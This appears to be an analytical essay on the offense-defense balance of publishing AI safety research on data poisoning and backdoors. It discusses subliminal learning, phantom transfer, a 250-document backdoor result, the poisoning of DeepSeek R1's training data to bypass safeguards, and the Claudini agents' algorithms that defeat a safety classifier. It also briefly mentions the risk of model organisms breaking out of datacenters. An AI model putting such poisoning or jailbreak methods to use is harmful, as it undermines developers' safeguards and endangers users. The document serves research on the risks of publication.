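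The same is true of *AI Integrity*, although it says that attacks on AI systems through their training data are already happening. Its one example is from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used for training. The text let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. This shows that one person can get poisoned data into a major model, but *AI Integrity* does not connect the attack to any model organism, and the attacker was himself a researcher.

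The absence of reported attacks is stronger evidence that none have happened when an attack would probably be noticed. Successful poisoning is meant to go unnoticed, and phantom transfer had been public for only ten months by December 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that we initially put the chance that an attacker has used the method at 30%, and the chance that such use would have become public at one in five. The absence of reports then lowers the first estimate only to about 26%. The lack of known Rowhammer attacks is more informative, because researchers have had more than a decade to hear of one. It suggests that a widely known and thoroughly developed idea can remain unattractive to real attackers, who may have easier ways to achieve their aims. An attacker who wants a biased chatbot may likewise find it easier to bribe an employee than to master phantom transfer.

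The third condition, that attackers would not soon have found the idea anyway, is the hardest to check because it concerns what would have happened without the demonstration. Rowhammer is a rare case where some evidence exists. Intel's earliest patent on the problem became public while Kim's paper was still under review, so a determined reader of patents could have found the flaw at about the same time, though without the measurements that made it look exploitable. The paper may have brought attacks forward by an unknown number of months instead of making them possible.

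For subliminal learning, the evidence concerns only the second step, from a published curiosity to an attack. That step was short, since phantom transfer appeared about seven months after the original report. It was also inexpensive. Draganov and colleagues spent several thousand dollars on the whole study, and training one of the open-weight students took about an hour on a single high-end chip. The evidence doesn't show how long attackers would have needed to think of training on number lists themselves. Many companies train models on other models' output, so someone might have noticed strange preferences by accident, but an unexplained preference is easy to overlook.

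Both precedents also suffer from selection bias. They are known as examples of direction because somebody developed the idea, while the many demonstrations that led nowhere don't get this attention. AuditBench alone contains 56 model organisms, and an attacker reading the literature in advance would not know which ideas were worth a month of work. In the model above, this lowers $q$ for a typical demonstration, even if $q$ was high for the few that people remember.

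How much a demonstration helps an attacker also depends on who the attacker is. A government with its own AI researchers could probably find many such ideas unaided and do the difficult engineering. A small group would gain more from learning which ideas are promising, but often couldn't finish the work. This limits the harm from an idea alone. It limits the harm less when safety researchers develop the idea and publish the code, because a small group can then skip much of the work it would have found hardest.

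## Do attackers or defenders gain more from publication?

Souly and colleagues published their finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, although they could have told the main AI companies in private. Anthropic, which ran the study with two British institutes, accepted that publication might encourage people to try such attacks but expected defenders to gain more. Its main reason was that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. Anthropic also wanted to warn developers about an attack they might have thought impossible. It thought attackers would learn less, because their main difficulty was getting any text into the training data at all. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. The UK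 AI Security Institute, one of the partners, said it hoped to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models.

### The advantage of moving second

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues made the argument about the order of moves four years earlier, in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). They studied tools such as Fawkes, which people use to subtly alter their photos before posting them. A face recognizer trained on the altered photos should then fail on normal ones. The "attackers" here are people protecting their privacy, but they are in the same position as any poisoner. Once a company has scraped a photo, its owner can't change it, so the alteration has to defeat every model that anyone later trains on it.

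Fawkes came out in July 2020, and its alterations did not work against a recognition model released the following March. A company that did not want to wait for a better model could run the public tool on other people's photos and train its own model to recognize faces with and without the alterations. Radiya-Dixit's team did this, and the model identified the tool's users with high accuracy. The team could also detect altered photos almost perfectly. Both defenses relied on public access to the attack, which supports Anthropic's view that publishing an attack can help the defender.

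Developers of language models are in a weaker position. Faces change slowly, so a face recognition company can keep using old photos and ignore new ones until it has a defense against the latest tool. A chatbot developer needs recent text, and some of it may come from attackers who have read about the latest defenses. That knowledge can help them get past a defense. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) cites two attacks on image classifiers that withstood random flipping and cropping because their designers had included flipped and cropped images when they tuned the poison. The attacker still moves first in each round, but he can learn from earlier rounds. Waiting is also riskier for a chatbot developer, since a poisoned model may harm users in the meantime.

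Moving second helps defenders only if they can inspect the model or its training data. A company that builds on an open-weight model has the parameters but often not the training data, and someone who uses a chatbot online has neither. A published warning protects them only if the original developer acts on it.

A defender with full access may still not know what to look for. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asked whether an attacker could plant a trigger that nobody else could work out, much as only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature. Let $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker trains a model on a set $S$ of $m$ examples labeled according to this rule. Now define

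$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x)$$

where $B$ is 1 if the backdoor fires on $x$ and 0 otherwise. If the attack works, the backdoor fires on nearly all inputs with the trigger and on hardly any others, so $h_S$ almost always agrees with $V$. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned the rule from $m$ examples. A defender with $m$ labeled examples of his own could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning cannot plant it in the first place. Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and stayed out of the defender's reach.

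The proof covers only backdoors whose secret reaches the model through the labels of the poisoned data. An attacker who edits the parameters directly can do better. The defender also needs labeled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that full access to the model doesn't provide them. In Souly's experiment, the defender might need 250 examples of a phrase he has never heard of. If he could find those examples in the training data, he could delete them. Developers learn from publication that such a phrase might exist, which may persuade them to look, but they can't learn from it which phrase a real attacker has chosen.

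### Is access the real obstacle?

Anthropic's point about access is convincing for an attacker who controls a page that is certain to be included in the training data. However, Souly's main experiments scattered separate documents through the data, so they don't show whether one very long page would work as well. The point is less convincing for an attacker who has to plant text in many places without knowing which of it will be included. By Graf's estimate, planting 250 documents through website comments takes about 190,000 attempts. If the attack had required the 0.1% poison rate used in earlier work, poisoning Souly's largest model would have taken roughly 115 million attempts. The total is the number of documents needed times the average number of attempts to plant each one. By showing that far fewer documents are enough, the published result made a hopeless project feasible for this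 attacker, though still laborious.

Other attackers already have access. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, note that model developers control training directly and that governments can compel them to change it. Governments can also influence foreign models through public text. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when prompted in simplified Chinese, and attribute this to the Chinese government's influence over the available text. A government with that much influence gains little from learning that 250 documents are enough.

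Some apparent evidence that attackers can easily access training data probably involves web search instead. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who posted an invented ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put their own name first. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Companies don't retrain their models that fast, so the chatbots presumably found the page by searching the web.

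There is better evidence that publication can encourage attackers. In January 2026, a group launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to embed links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted data. The Register reported in *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* that the campaign was inspired by Anthropic's October paper on poisoning, which had come out about three months earlier. The paper was security research, not a model organism, but the case shows that the risk Anthropic acknowledged was real.

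The paper apparently motivated the campaign's organizers, but they don't seem to have learned much from it about how to attack. According to Futurism, their data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs, and they want to damage AI models in general. The method the paper demonstrated doesn't suit that goal, because general damage, unlike Souly's attack, doesn't depend on a trigger. Halder's results suggest that the poison rate matters when there is no trigger, so a few hundred pages of bad code should do almost nothing to a large model. Futurism added that it was unclear how many website owners would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the data.

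### Ideas, data, code and weights

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a more general account. Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't put it to use. It helps defenders more if it gets additional people working on a solution, if an adequate solution exists, and if the people who need it can adopt it easily. Disclosing a software flaw often favors defense because the vendor can usually write and distribute a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own field.

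Most of the conditions that favor defenders seem to hold for the poisoning of pretraining data. Few companies train large models from scratch, and they have staff who read such papers and can change how the company filters data. It is doubtful, however, that an adequate solution exists. The small number of companies also weakens the case for publication, because researchers could warn most of them privately. Private warnings wouldn't work for fine-tuning, because too many businesses do it for anyone to notify them all.

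Researchers can also publish part of their work. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues stress that a laboratory can choose what to release, to whom and when. They note that it can publish withheld work later but can't take back what it has published. The answers to Shevlane and Dafoe's questions differ for an idea, a dataset, a program and a trained model.

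An idea is the easiest of these for an attacker to pick up. Developers can learn from it just as quickly. They can learn, for example, that reading their training data is not enough to rule out phantom transfer, but the warning helps them little at first if they have no better way to screen the data.

Publishing datasets from model organisms seems to help defenders more than attackers. Most would make poor poison, as the diluted "Sleeper Agents" data did. Developers can use them as labeled examples for building and testing filters, which Kaneko's defender lacks, but the datasets reveal only the researchers' own triggers. A dataset already optimized as an attack is more dangerous because an attacker could plant it unchanged.

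Published code lets an attacker make new poison for new targets while skipping much of the engineering. It can also help defenders. Fawkes, for example, let Radiya-Dixit's team make as many altered photos as they needed for their defense. The team adds that a tool with secret randomness for each user might prevent this defense, but nobody had built one. Phantom transfer still lacks a reliable defense, so its published code probably helps attackers now and may help defenders later. Wasil's team would presumably favor a middle course, such as giving the code first to developers and researchers who can work on a defense.

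The weights (the trained parameters) of a model organism are of little direct use to someone who wants to poison another company's model. The attacker could have the organism write training data, or upload it under another name and hope that people use it. Defenders can use the weights to practice finding hidden behavior in a model where someone already knows what is hidden. Weights are therefore probably the safest of the four to release for now, though a reader of the 2023 agenda might expect the opposite.

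*Model Organisms of Misalignment* treated the risk as low on the condition that nobody released the organisms publicly. In that case, according to the paper, the concrete danger was that a model might influence the researchers, break out of its datacenter or do something else highly dangerous from a narrow deployment. Later projects have released their organisms. The AuditBench models and their training data are public, as are the 80 organisms that Wang, Bau and Wallace tested.

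These releases are less reckless than the comparison suggests. The condition concerned what a model might do by itself, and AuditBench's underlying model was already public and is far behind the best models of 2026. But the agenda also relied on 2023 models being weak, and its authors recommended reviewing their answers to such concerns as the work progressed. An organism built from one of today's strongest models would need a new assessment before release.

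### When engineering becomes cheap

Withholding code protects people only while the code is hard to write. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) shows how cheap difficult research has become in another field. The model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage fees to find an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that experts had reviewed for two years. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The researcher who supervised the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave it project-management advice.

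Earlier researchers had published a proof that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. They had not established whether anyone could, and the model found one. Humans supplied the direction and an AI system did most of the remaining work. According to the reply, attackers would use demonstrations in the same way. However, defenders had an advantage here that they lack with poisoning, because Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, a month before publishing it, and nobody had deployed HAWK yet.

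The same report describes an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude at first would not work on the problem because it considered an improvement impossible. A researcher gave it no technical hints but kept telling it to search for new attacks, and after three days it came up with the key idea. A published demonstration might have a similar effect on an attacker's AI system by showing that success is possible. But the researcher needed only encouragement, without any such demonstration.

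*Claudini* (2026) is closer to the subject, although it concerns attacks on finished models, not poisoning. AI agents designed algorithms that search for text that gets past a model's safeguards when added to a prompt. Against an OpenAI safety classifier, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of harmful requests the agents had not seen, compared with less than 50% for the best published one. Algorithms the agents had developed on small, unrelated models also worked against a larger model trained to resist such attacks. But every attack needed access to the target model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

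The agents mostly recombined and tuned methods from a library of more than 30 published attacks, and they rarely produced new ideas. When one agent started with a single older method and internet access instead of the library, the lowest error it reached was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the library. Published work therefore helped the agent a great deal. But the library also contained working code and past results, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ideas and how much from the code.

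The researchers released all the attacks their agents had discovered. They argued that the attacks were not a large jump in strength, that they require access to a model's internals, and that secrecy would help only the attackers who would find the vulnerabilities anyway. Their own experiment weakens this last argument a little. An agent without the library did much worse, so some attackers might not have found equally good ways to exploit the vulnerabilities on their own.

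Cheap engineering might seem to make a good direction more valuable, since direction would then be most of what an attacker still lacks. The simple model of an attacker's search gives a more complicated answer. Suppose he can afford to try $n$ ideas, where $n$ is at least 1. Each has a probability $p$ of working, and a demonstration raises the probability for one of them to $q$. The demonstration then raises his chance of at least one success by

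$$(1-p)^n-(1-q)(1-p)^{n-1}=(q-p)(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

With the same invented numbers as before, $p=2\%$ and $q=30\%$, his chances are:

| Ideas he can afford to try | Without the demonstration | With the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 42% |
| 50 | 64% | 74% |
| 200 | 98% | 99% |

If AI makes each attempt at an attack much cheaper, demonstrations become more dangerous mainly in the hands of weaker attackers, because a demonstration helps most when an attacker can afford only a few attempts. A small group that could not afford any may become able to afford one or ten, and it gains a lot from knowing where to start. A government that could already afford 50 may become able to try hundreds, which makes the demonstration almost worthless to it.

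This model assumes that the attacker can tell when an idea has worked. The agents in *Claudini* received a score after every attempt. Someone who poisons fine-tuning data can get similar feedback by training a copy of an open-weight model, which took Draganov's team about an hour. Someone who poisons another company's pretraining data may have to wait for the finished model, and automation can't shorten that wait.

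Research on defense suggests that AI agents may need less direction than the reply assumes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. For seven of the problems, the researchers compared 30 runs in which the agents began with an experienced researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own. The human ideas made no difference on average. All the agents had first read a survey of earlier work, so this result is consistent with the finding that agents do badly without a library. It suggests that one more idea adds little when an agent already has the literature. If attackers' agents are similar, a new demonstration would matter mainly when it shows something the literature doesn't already suggest, as subliminal learning did.

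The study also shows that defense can become much cheaper. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not refine their proposals and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The same tools can also directly serve both attackers and defenders. For the 2026 paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers used one automated search system, AlphaEvolve, both to improve detectors that read a model's internal activity and to find stronger adversarial prompts.

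Attackers may still save more than defenders. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose problems with public benchmarks, so their agents could measure every improvement. An attacker can also measure progress, because he knows the trigger and the behavior he wants. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor has no score to optimize. Published datasets and model organisms can provide a score for the kinds of attack researchers have already thought of, which is a good reason to release them.

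Checking the results can also take longer than producing them. The AES attack took the model a week to develop, and two researchers then spent almost a month making sure it was correct. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because the researchers could run it from start to finish. An attacker can test a backdoor by typing in the trigger, but a developer has no comparable test to show that a model doesn't contain one.
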